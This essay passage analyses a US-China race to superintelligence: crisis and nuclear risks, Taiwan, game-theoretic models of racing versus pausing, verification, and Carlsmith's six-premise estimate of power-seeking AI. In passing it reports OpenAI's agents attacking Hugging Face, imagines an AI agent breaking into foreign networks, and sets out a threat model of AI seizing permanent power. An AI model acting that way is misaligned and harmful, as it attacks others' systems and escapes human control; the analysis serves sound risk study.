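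A government's fear of losing its nuclear weapons could do more harm than a rival's actual ability to destroy them. Fearon doubts that a government would launch a planned first strike just because AI had improved its chances. He worries more about a tense crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. Countries may also respond to a threat against their nuclear forces with dangerous measures. Concern about American missile defence seems to have helped persuade Russia to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances by itself. To guard against hackers, a government could build missiles that nobody can contact after launch, but then it could not call them back.

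These measures took years during the Cold War, and diplomats had time to build safeguards around them. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that AI could change the military balance within weeks or months. He also describes a "flash war", named after the stock market's flash crash of 2010, in which automated systems react to one another and do serious damage before people understand what is happening. Hotlines may be too slow to help unless governments prepare them for this.

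Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, make a similar point about smaller wars in which great powers back opposite sides. Apart from the Korean War, in which American and Chinese troops fought each other, such wars did not lead to direct war between great powers during the Cold War. Kempkey and colleagues credit crisis management that sometimes barely succeeded. Leaders had hours to decide, could talk directly to each other, recognised each other's nuclear red lines, and could distance themselves from what their allies did. Kempkey and colleagues expect AI to leave leaders less time to decide and make it harder for them to distance themselves from allies, but are less certain about the overall effect because they think AI could also provide better tools for managing crises.

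The risk of an AI system itself launching nuclear weapons is probably a small part of the danger. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that AI won't start a nuclear war anytime soon because people still make the political decision to use these weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues are less confident that every nuclear power would follow such a rule, because the Soviet Union built its "dead hand" system partly to automate retaliation, and a weaker country losing ground might do the same. Even when officials formally make the decision, they may rely too much on an AI system's warning or advice.

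Only some of this risk comes from racing. Armies would automate their weapons even if nobody were trying to build superintelligence, because faster targeting is useful in any war. Racing adds to the risk mainly by leaving less time to test military systems, agree on procedures and learn how the other side's systems behave.

### Taiwan

Of existing disputes, a race would be most likely to worsen the one over Taiwan. Nvidia and other American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips but depend on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them. A blockade or invasion could interrupt the supply of chips to American data centres.

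In Fearon's auction of risk, nuclear war becomes more likely as both sides care more about the outcome. China already claims Taiwan as its own territory, and the United States has long had strategic reasons to keep China from taking it. If both governments also come to believe that AI will decide which of them dominates the other, and that AI depends on Taiwan's factories, each will be willing to run more risk.

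Chip controls already keep Chinese companies from buying the best of TSMC's output, so a war that destroyed its factories in Taiwan would probably do more immediate harm to American AI than to Chinese AI. If China were losing the race, its officials might count this as an advantage of attacking. But the loss of trade, the danger of nuclear war and the possibility that the invasion would fail are all much larger considerations. Chips therefore seem unlikely to be the main reason for an invasion, but they might affect when it happened or how hard the United States fought.

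Mueller points out that either side in a war over Taiwan might also attack the other's AI companies and data centres to weaken its economy or army, even if AI played no part in causing the war.

### Whether leaders would risk nuclear war over software

The history of nuclear weapons gives good reason to doubt that governments would attack each other over AI. In the 1940s the United States did not attack the Soviet nuclear programme, though it knew that a Soviet bomb would end its monopoly. It considered attacking China's programme before the first Chinese test in 1964 but decided against it. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and both Israel and the United States struck Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when they were attacked, while the United States and China both have them.

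Nuclear weapons were also a much more obvious threat than AI is. Everyone had seen what they could do to a city. A leader who wants to attack a data centre has to persuade his generals and allies that the next model will be decisive. If Fearon is right that the next model won't be decisive, the leaders of a nuclear power that comes second have no good reason to panic.

But leaders act on their own beliefs, which may differ from Fearon's assessment. Mueller considers their beliefs about AGI more important to stability than how close it really is. Governments have also taken nuclear risks over weapons that changed the military balance only modestly. In 1962 the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy responded with a naval blockade that he thought might well lead to war. Both governments were willing to make a nuclear war more likely, though neither wanted one. A similar crisis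 over AI could begin with an ultimatum or a blockade by leaders who would not see themselves as risking nuclear war over software.

### The argument that going faster is safer

Sarah Kreps argues in the collection she wrote with Brundage and colleagues that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when governments know something important is coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have got. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. If AGI arrived sooner, that period would be shorter. AGI might then help keep the peace by simulating how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions, warning leaders of reactions they had not foreseen.

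Her argument depends on governments being able to follow one another's progress, for example through published test results and information about how much computing power companies use. She wants countries to treat AGI as shared infrastructure and objects to the current view of it as a secret weapon for whoever builds it first. Racing countries have strong reasons to hide their best models and methods, so her argument supports fast, open development more than it supports racing. She acknowledges that a country that discloses its progress could fall behind one that does not.

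She also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, in which case speeding up could remove many years of uncertainty. If AGI is only a few years away, as many developers now expect, speeding up would remove much less, and the last months before AGI arrives could be the most dangerous. An agreement that let each side inspect the other's chips would reduce the same uncertainty without requiring either side to speed up.

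### How likely a war is

No two great powers have fought a full-scale war since the Korean War, in which the United States and China fought each other, ended in 1953. This record is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out a substantial risk. If the chance of a great-power war had been 1% every year, the world would still have had a nearly even chance of avoiding one for the 73 years since. A 4% annual chance is much harder to reconcile with the record, because a peace this long would then happen only about one time in twenty.

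Forecasts of the worst wars give lower probabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median specialist gave 8%. Spread evenly over the century, these come to roughly 0.5% and 1% per decade. They exclude a war over Taiwan that stayed conventional, so they are too low for w as a whole. But they include wars between any nuclear powers, so they may be too high for the part of w that racing affects.

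Published estimates of how much an AI race would add to the risk of war are even harder to find. RAND finds war unlikely but gives no percentage, and Kempkey and colleagues decline to estimate the risk of great-power war. An invented example can show how much the answer matters. Suppose the chance of a war in the next ten years is 5% without a race and 7.5% with one. Racing would then add 0.25 percentage points of expected harm if the severity of war is set at 0.1, or 1.25 points if it is set at 0.5. Both are smaller than the 4.5-point increase in m that would cancel the benefit of removing Caplan's 5% risk of lock-in.

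If leaders on both sides believed the winner would dominate the loser, racing could increase the chance of war much more. An increase from 5% to 15%, at a severity of 0.5, would add five percentage points of expected harm, which equals Caplan's entire estimate of the risk of lock-in. Leaders are most likely to believe this if the lead really is decisive, which is also when racing could prevent the most lock-in.

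Racing's effect on the risk of war also depends on how likely war would be under the alternatives. If the United States stopped alone and China approached AGI first, American officials would be tempted to attack. A verified agreement could end in a crisis if one side caught the other cheating. These risks reduce the difference that racing makes, but an agreement with inspections would at least give both governments better information than a race would.

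### Whether chip controls carry the same danger

Chip controls don't require anyone to test less, so they avoid some of the danger that comes with haste. But the commitment problem depends on how far states expect power to shift, whether the leader sped up or held its rival back. If controls gave the United States a two-year lead that China believed would be decisive, China would have the same reason to attack as if the United States had gained that lead by racing.

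The classic warning is the American oil embargo on Japan in 1941. Japan imported most of its oil from the United States, and its leaders expected their fleet to run out of fuel while the American navy grew. They attacked Pearl Harbor a few months later. China is much less desperate, because its army can operate without Nvidia's chips, and its companies can make weaker chips at home or rent better ones abroad. Since the United States introduced broad chip export controls in October 2022, China has mostly responded with trade restrictions of its own, including limits on exports of rare earths and other materials.

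Chip controls may be more dangerous than racing in one respect, because each chip China cannot buy from Taiwan reduces what it would lose if the factories there stopped working. Brundage adds that separate American and Chinese supply chains would weaken the incentive to negotiate, since neither side would need the other's chips.

A government can also relax controls gradually in return for concessions, and he suggests making access to advanced chips depend on meeting verified safety standards. This would give China a way to reduce its disadvantage without a war. A country that has already built superintelligence has less to offer a worried rival, because it can only promise not to use the technology.

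## How the rival's response changes the comparison

The examples so far have mostly held China's speed fixed, but China can speed up if the US does. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead and skip three months of testing to extend their lead. If Chinese developers also skip three months, the lead is still eight months and both countries' AI is less safe. In the formula, k stays the same while m rises, and w may rise too, so racing only adds harm in this case.

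The effect of slowing down also depends on China's response. If China matches an American pause, the United States keeps its whole lead. Comparing the policies therefore requires estimating how China would act under each. Several researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, to work out when each side would match the other.

### When holding back is a losing move

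In the RAND paper *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) describe two identical countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated pace without knowing the other's choice. Acceleration takes resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one country will build AGI and receive a benefit, A. The other receives a smaller benefit, B, from using that AGI. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both bear a penalty, c, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war.

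Accelerating alone raises a country's expected benefit by (0.5 − x) × (A − B). The comparison depends on whether this gain is larger than c, the harm from the shared danger. If A is 1, B is close to 0 and x is 0.3, the gain is about 0.2. The table shows what each country receives when c is 0.1 or 0.3.

| Choices | Danger costs 0.1 | Danger costs 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the normal pace | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |
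| One accelerates | 0.6 for it, 0.2 for the other | 0.4 for it, 0 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 0.4 each | 0.2 each |

If accelerating lowers a country's payoff by 0.1, each country still does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. Both therefore accelerate and get 0.4, although both would have had 0.5 if neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A country that accelerates first gets 0.6 only until its rival follows.

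At a cost of 0.3, each country does best by doing what the other does. This is a coordination game, in which mutual restraint is stable if both countries expect it. But holding back alone gives a country its worst outcome, so in this example a country should hold back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will too.

Katzke and Futerman think the dangers of a race to superintelligence are so large that the race is a coordination game, which they call a trust dilemma, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, a treaty needs penalties large enough to deter cheating, and they doubt that any realistic penalty could outweigh a state's survival. In a trust dilemma, neither side wants to cheat on a partner that complies, so a treaty only has to give each side confidence that the other is complying.

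The RAND model may make racing look better than it is, because it subtracts the same amount for danger whether one country accelerates or both do. In the model, a country adds no risk by joining a race that has already begun. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a different assumption would change the game. If a second racer raised the amount for danger from 0.3 to 0.6, joining would leave a country with −0.1 instead of 0, and it would do better to hold back in every case. This assumption seems more realistic if misaligned AI can do great harm before anyone wins. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not depend on which country was ahead, and a second careless developer would add a second source of such attacks.

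In another version of the game, countries make this choice in every round until AGI arrives, and meanwhile earn returns from ordinary progress, such as better products. A country can threaten to accelerate permanently if its rival accelerates. The threat works best when the countries expect many more rounds and earn more in them by restraint than by racing. They can expect about nine years of returns before AGI if it has a 10% chance of arriving each year, but only one if the chance is 50%. Believing that AGI is close therefore makes restraint harder to sustain.

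### Why a shared danger may not deter anyone

Finance theory normally advises investors facing great uncertainty to wait, because waiting helps them avoid expensive mistakes. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) asks why the United States and China are hurrying instead. In his model, either country can deploy AGI at any moment, and more time spent on safety research makes the AGI more likely to be safe. The country that deploys first (the leader) pays an investment cost, I. With probability π, the AGI is safe and produces a value V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise, a catastrophe does damage D to each country.

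- Leader's payoff = (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I
- Follower's payoff = S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same whether a country leads or follows, so it doesn't affect which the country prefers. Suppose AGI is worth 100, has an 80% chance of being safe and costs 10 to build, a catastrophe would mean a loss of 500, and the follower gets no share of the benefits. Leading is then worth 80 − 100 − 10 = −30, while following is worth −100. Each country would rather deploy, even though it expects to be worse off than if nobody had. Tan calls the range of AGI values where this happens the suicide region, which in this example runs from 12.5 to 137.5.

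Under nuclear deterrence, a country that does not launch a first strike can usually expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes striking less attractive. In Tan's model, by contrast, a country that waits can still be destroyed by its rival's accident.

But the catastrophe cancels out only because Tan assumes that if one country doesn't deploy now, the other will. If neither deploys, neither suffers the catastrophe, and both gain time for safety research. In the example above, a country that waits gets a payoff of −100 if its rival deploys and 0 if it doesn't, so deploying, with a payoff of −30, is better only if the rival is more than 30% likely to deploy at once. When that probability is lower, the size of the catastrophe matters again. Tan has therefore described what happens when each country is almost certain that the other is about to act, which is not yet true of the United States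 and China.

His model also explains why people who fear AI may race hardest. A country that believes its own AGI would be safer than its rival's has an extra reason to go first, which Tan calls the saviour premium. It equals D multiplied by the difference between the two chances of safety. In the example, if a country believes its AGI would be ten percentage points safer, the premium is 50, five times the cost of the investment. The country would go first even if AGI had no value, and a worse catastrophe would make it more eager. Both countries can believe their own AGI would be safer, though at most one can be right. Tan cites Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman as people who justify joining the race this way.

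In the model, sharing the prize could slow a race. Neither country in this example would have a reason to hurry if the follower were sure to receive about 44% of the value. That is a much larger share than anyone has publicly offered China, and China would have to believe that a victorious America would hand it over. Making the leader liable for damage could also work in theory. But when the winner takes everything, the leader would have to be liable for the full cost of the catastrophe, and after a real one there might be nobody left to collect the money.

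Tan expects that even a serious accident would not slow the race, because it would mainly change beliefs about the size of D. The evidence so far in 2026 is mixed. The Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to pause and Amodei to call for pacing, but it did not lead either government to slow down.

### When a state would rather pause

In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask how bad a catastrophe must be before a pause serves a state's own interest. The paper has not been peer reviewed. Most of them work at KU Leuven in Belgium, and two have ties to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until its makers can show it is safe.

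In the paper's model, two states, one possibly ahead of the other, each choose to race or to pause. The paper calls a pause a moratorium, but one state still ends up with superintelligence. Racing improves a state's chance of winning against a rival that pauses. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure the paper bases on expert surveys, while a state that wins after pausing has no chance of causing one. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe is worth −C.

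The states' best choices produce four regimes:

- **Preemption:** both race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe.
- **Trust:** each prefers to pause if the other does, but will race if it expects the other to race.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it.
- **Safe Harmony:** both pause.

The paper gives formulas for the value of C at which each state changes its choice. The results below are for a winner-takes-all race with little doubt about how to build the technology. The state described as "well ahead" has an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

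| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Equal states | One state well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preemption | Preemption |
| 2 | Trust | Subversion |
| 5 | Trust | Safe Harmony |
| 10 | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

States are more inclined to pause when a catastrophe would do more harm or when the winner's advantage, W, is smaller. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the level of harm at which a mutual pause between equal states first becomes stable drops from about 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling the model's measure of uncertainty about the technology has a similar effect, because a sprint is then less likely to decide the result.

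The effect of a lead depends on how much worse a catastrophe is than defeat. When it is only moderately worse, a large lead makes the leader careful and the follower reckless, much as in Stafford and colleagues' model of safety. When it is much worse, a lead makes a mutual pause more secure. The leader will pause anyway, so the follower need not worry about being tricked, and the follower would rather lose than take a 15% risk of disaster.

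These costs can be converted into the severity weights used in the main comparison. If defeat is a fraction h as bad as loss of control, then C is (1 − h) / h in a winner-takes-all race. For equal states, a mutual pause becomes possible when h is below about 0.39, and neither state needs to trust the other when h is below about 0.1. An official who thinks lock-in is 0.8 as bad as loss of control, and that half of all defeats would end in lock-in, would put h at 0.4 and race. If the same official thought only one defeat in ten would end in lock-in, h would be 0.08 and pausing would be better whatever the rival did.

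A race looks rational mainly because of the belief that coming second means permanent subjection. Chinese officials can reason the same way about an American victory.

Roussel and colleagues think that governments increasingly see loss of control over AI as harmful. They cite open letters from scientists, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit that year. But most of this evidence is Western, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Roussel and colleagues concede that competition still dominates and that there currently seems to be limited room for a moratorium.

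### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

An American sprint meant to win an AI race with China could start that race by prompting China to speed up. This is less likely if China is already racing as fast as it can, because it would have little capacity left to respond.

People who think China is racing can point to its companies and its government. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, cited Alibaba chief executive Eddie Wu's roadmap to superintelligence, which includes more than $53 billion in investment. The institute argued that if the United States stopped alone, it would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Tan describes the two countries as already in a full arms race, and mentions Chinese state investment in data centres and an industrial policy that prioritises independence in AI.

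Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, is the best-known critic of this view. In his chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he argues that there is little evidence of a Chinese race for decisive AI dominance, and that the story is dangerous because governments may make it true by acting on it. His 2026 paper with Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim examines how technology companies have used the story to gain political influence. Rendall and colleagues share his doubts and cite both works.

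Abraham and colleagues also mention evidence that the United States may be focusing on the strongest models while China focuses on getting AI into wide use. China's "AI Plus" plan, which its State Council published in August 2025, fits this pattern. It aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and sets no date for AGI.

Alibaba's plan shows what one company hopes to build, while the state's plans show what the government is prepared to say in public. Companies do most of the racing in the United States too, so it would be unfair to require a Chinese Manhattan Project before calling China a competitor. But the distinction between company and government goals helps predict China's response. A government that has not staked its security on reaching superintelligence first gives up less by restraining its companies.

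If American companies sped up or slowed down, Chinese companies would also partly do the same, even without a decision in Beijing, because they learn from American models.

### Whether China would match a slowdown on purpose

China's first reaction to Amodei's September essay was hostile. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (The Korea Times, *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*, 2026). The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". That same weekend, Chen Yixin, a senior security official, accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hold back other countries' innovation.

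These complaints were about containment, since Amodei had combined pacing with chip controls. The reported statements neither reject nor offer a limit that would bind both countries equally. China has called for global rules on AI. It also presents itself as a leader in open-source models, which could make pacing harder because no government can take back a model once a company has published it for anyone to download.

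China also has no American slowdown to match. President Trump called the efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. After his September summit with Xi, he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He added that a leader does not open its technology to others. Although he thinks the lead is longer than the seven to nine months that most analysts estimate, he is unwilling to give up any of it by slowing down.

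At the summit, the US and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on communication between their armed forces in a crisis. According to InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House had not said when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover, or what information each side would share.

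Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* said that before using the channel, each government would need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an obvious reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the summit's limited results might be close to the most the relationship could bear. He thought the United States was ahead, but China was close enough to believe it could catch up. In Roussel and colleagues' analysis, a follower in that position is tempted to race while the leader pauses.

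A matched slowdown therefore looks unlikely within the next year. The prospects are better over several years, since both governments now discuss the subject and neither has refused limits on principle. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that cooperation was also a major difficulty in simulated AI races with human players. It was most likely when players recognised the problem early, built trust over years and then agreed on treaties with strong verification. A later RAND model in Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) suggests that dangers that accumulate as AI advances could also create conditions for cooperation. If AGI arrived within two years, however, there would be little time to build the trust needed.

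### What each side could check

Verification matters in every version of the RAND game, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate will always accelerate too. Threats to punish cheating also depend on detecting it. How much cheating an inspector could detect depends on what the agreement limits.

Large data centres are the easiest to monitor. They need enormous amounts of electricity and specialised chips that very few factories can make, which is why the *Plan A* scenario builds its inspections around chips. Model releases are also easy to observe, but limiting them would still let companies use stronger models internally.

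It is much harder to tell what the chips are doing. A data centre that serves customers today could train a new model tomorrow, so inspectors would need either equipment that records how chips are used or people on site. A better training method can also yield a stronger model from the same chips, and researchers can develop one without building anything a satellite would see. Limits on how companies use AI for research would be even harder to check. Amodei's proposed waiting period would probably need evaluators inside the laboratories, and neither government is likely to welcome the other's evaluators soon.

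Past arms agreements show why verification matters. Abraham and colleagues cite nuclear arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention as examples of rivals restraining themselves. Satellites could count missile silos, and later nuclear treaties added inspections on the ground. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after signing it. Large data centres, like missile silos, are hard to hide, so an AI agreement that limited them would be easier to verify than one that limited research methods, which could continue in secret as the Soviet programme did.

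The incident channel could provide an easy early test of whether each side reports honestly. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese company's network, the company's own records would show roughly what had happened. Chinese officials could compare those records with Washington's account, and American officials could do the same after a Chinese incident. Honest reports would give each side some evidence that the other admits embarrassing facts, though they would not prove that either was obeying a limit on training.

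Knowing more about a rival's progress can make a race safer or more dangerous. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm a race while both countries are far from AGI, because a country that knows its rival cannot deploy soon has time to be careful. Near the end, monitoring could have the opposite effect, because a country that sees its rival about to win may deploy an unsafe system in self-defence. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found a similar danger in letting teams know exactly how close they are.

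An agreement could reduce that danger by having inspectors report only whether a data centre is staying within an agreed limit, not how capable its models are. Each government would then learn whether the other was complying, but not how close it was to winning. This works only if the limit stops both countries well short of a decisive system. If it lets them come within a few weeks of one, either could break the agreement and finish before the other had time to respond.

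## What follows from an argument with many premises

The case for racing depends on several claims all being true, so it is weaker than any one of them. If an argument needs six independent premises and each is 80% likely, the chance that all six are true is only about 26% (0.8⁶). Someone could therefore find each premise convincing and still have good reason to doubt the argument as a whole.

A conjunctive argument needs all of its premises to be true, while a disjunctive argument needs only one. If a project faces six independent dangers, each with a 20% chance of ruining it, the chance that at least one does is about 74%. The calculation is the same as for a conjunctive argument, because the project survives only if it escapes all six.

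Both kinds of reasoning appear in the debate about racing, and both can mislead. The clearest example of conjunctive reasoning comes from the literature on loss of control.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated how likely AI is to permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He wrote the paper while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He considered systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power (such as research, strategy or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. His argument has six premises, and he gave each a probability that assumes all the earlier premises are true.

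| Premise | Probability | Chance that all hold so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
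| This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

No single premise looks far-fetched, but the probability that all of them hold is only about 5%. Carlsmith is unsure about the premises with the middle figures. He thinks it would be very hard to build a system that never sought power, but it might not be so hard to build one that behaves well in the circumstances it actually meets, and ordinary testing should catch many failures. He expects less responsible developers to use risky systems anyway and to pressure others to follow. But $1 trillion in damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and people might well respond to a disaster of that size before it became permanent.

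He considered the result uncertain. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%. By May 2022 he had raised his own estimate to more than 10%. Modest increases in several probabilities can produce a change of that size. If the first five rose to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, the product would be about 10%.

The 5% is also too low an estimate of m, the probability of loss of control, for a decision about racing. Anyone who recommends a race already expects very powerful AI and strong incentives to build it, and so accepts the first two premises. Multiplying the probabilities of the next three then gives a little over 10%, even with Carlsmith's original figures, which happens to match the median answer about loss of control in the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

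### When multiplying misleads

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that estimates of this kind usually come out too low. He calls the mistake the multiple stage fallacy. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the reference website Arbital, illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, because Trump would have to get through six stages and Silver gave him at best an even chance at each.

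By late March Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 75%. A candidate who has survived four difficult stages is probably much stronger than he first appeared, so his chances in the remaining ones should rise. Arbital accepts that a low estimate may have been reasonable in 2015. The mistake was to imagine Trump winning the early stages without considering what those wins would show about his strength. The forecast also treated a fight at the party convention as a necessary last stage, but Trump won so many delegates that it never took place.

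Anyone who multiplies the probabilities of an argument's premises must estimate each one assuming that the earlier premises are true, with everything that would imply, and must add the probability of reaching the same outcome by other routes. Even then, people tend to choose middling probabilities, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into more stages.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), Nate Soares, who was then running Yudkowsky's institute, worried that Carlsmith's 5% estimate was a product of the number of steps in his argument. Soares argued that someone who wants to seem reasonably uncertain will give each step about 50%, which yields about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's estimate lies between the two.

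Carlsmith had tried to check for this with a three-premise version of his argument. With the premises at 65%, 35% and 20%, it also came to about 5%. That is some evidence against Soares's charge, though Carlsmith admitted that he was by then used to thinking in terms of the six premises. Soares estimated a 77% chance of catastrophe with three premises and 69% with six, so the fallacy lowered his estimate by eight points even though he was on guard against it. The much larger gap between 5% and 77% comes from a disagreement about AI. Soares thinks AI is very hard to make safe and that people will squander any warnings.

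In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith defended multiplying the probabilities of premises when an argument really consists of separate claims. For example, a prediction that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them deserves a tiny probability. If a hidden cause connects several steps, he would make that cause its own premise and also account for the ways the outcome could happen without it.

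We learn little from the number of premises in an argument unless we also know how probable they are. *AI doom is not only disjunctive* points out that an event that needs ten things to happen is still likely if each has a probability of 99%. Multiplying those probabilities gives about 90%.

### The case for racing as a chain

Racing prevents authoritarian lock-in only if five claims are true, including that China is on course to get clearly ahead and that the democratic winner will stay democratic. If each claim is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. Few people would think it even 80% likely that China is on course to get clearly ahead, since the United States is leading now.

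But a critic who estimates the claims separately and multiplies them may make Silver's mistake, because some of them have a common cause. A very fast intelligence explosion would make it more likely both that a small lead is decisive and that a regime could soon do without human soldiers and police. Suppose there is a 30% chance of such an explosion, and each of these two claims has an 80% chance of being true if it happens and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Each claim is then 31% likely, and multiplying the two probabilities gives about 10%. The chance that both claims are true is about 20%, because they tend to be true in the same futures.

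The common cause, AI's decisive power, however, makes it less likely that the winner stays democratic. If AI is strong enough to defeat every foreign army, the few people who control it also have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens. Katzke and Futerman think this makes a successful coup far more likely. A supporter of racing who becomes more confident that AI will be decisive should therefore become less confident that an American victory would protect democracy.

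Lock-in can also happen without a Chinese victory, either within China alone or through an American coup. These routes raise k, the probability of authoritarian lock-in if people keep control, but the benefit of racing includes only the routes it makes less likely. Suppose there is a 4% chance of a Chinese regime ruling the world, a 10% chance of permanent authoritarian rule only within China, and a 3% chance of a permanent dictatorship that begins in the United States. The total chance of lock-in is then 17%. A race that halves the risk of Chinese world rule and leaves the other risks unchanged lowers the total by only two percentage points, to 15%.

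Correcting the simple product for common causes can strengthen the case for racing considerably. Including other routes to harm mostly raises the estimate of future harm without strengthening that case, unless a lead would also close some of those routes, for instance by slowing the export of surveillance systems.

Critics of racing should examine their own plans in the same way. Soares recommends that anyone who describes disaster as a chain of things that must go wrong also describe survival as a chain of things that must go right. For example, a verified agreement works only if China and the United States sign it, comply with it, and keep it in force long enough, and researchers use the time well. If each of these four conditions has an 80% chance of being met given the earlier ones, the chance of meeting all four is 41%.

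That figure is not quite the chance that an agreement is worthwhile, because a partial success may still help. Soares gave his own example, in which humanity's survival requires at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%), and competent researchers who take alignment seriously (60%), for a product of 22.5%. Carlsmith objected that humanity might survive without all three, since a weaker research community could still solve an easy problem. Similarly, an agreement that lasts three years instead of ten might leave time to fix some dangerous faults. If nobody signs, the two countries end up roughly where they started, though a late collapse could leave them worse off.

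### The costs of racing

Katzke and Futerman name three dangers (war, loss of control and the end of democracy in the winning country), and each requires several things to happen. For a preventive war, China would have to see an American project as a mortal threat, expect an attack to work, and expect a limited American response. For loss of control, developers in a hurry would have to skip safety work that would have mattered, the system would have to seek power as a result, and people would have to fail to stop it in time.

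However, a race can do great harm through any one of the three dangers. If each danger depends on three links, and each link has a 50% chance of holding, then each danger has a probability of 12.5%. If the dangers are also independent, a country that starts a race has a 33% chance of at least one of them: war, loss of control over AI, or loss of its democracy. The benefit depends on a chain of five claims, which at 50% each has a probability of only about 3%.

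This comparison looks devastating, but much of it comes from the way I have divided the arguments.

If the five claims behind the benefit are merged into three, their combined probability is also 12.5%. Listing many dangers can lead to the opposite mistake to Silver's. Twenty separate dangers at 10% each would give an 88% chance of disaster, and it is easy to think of twenty dangers. The links also have to describe what racing adds. A war over Taiwan or a misaligned AI could happen without a race, and the risk that would exist anyway is not an argument against racing.

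The argument's disjunctive form also does not settle how much harm a race causes. Any one of the three dangers is enough to make a race go badly, but a small added chance of war does not outweigh a large reduction in the chance of lock-in.

Soares takes the disjunctive view of loss of control much further than Carlsmith. His 2022 post *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, published under the name So8res, puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. He thinks most possible outcomes are ruinous and that humanity can avoid them only by a narrow path. For someone who agrees, m is so high that the structure of the argument for lock-in hardly matters.

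### The premise both sides share

Most of these premises support one side of the argument or the other, but the claim that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage supports both. This is Katzke and Futerman's central point. They assume the claim is true because supporters of racing do, and ask what else follows from it.

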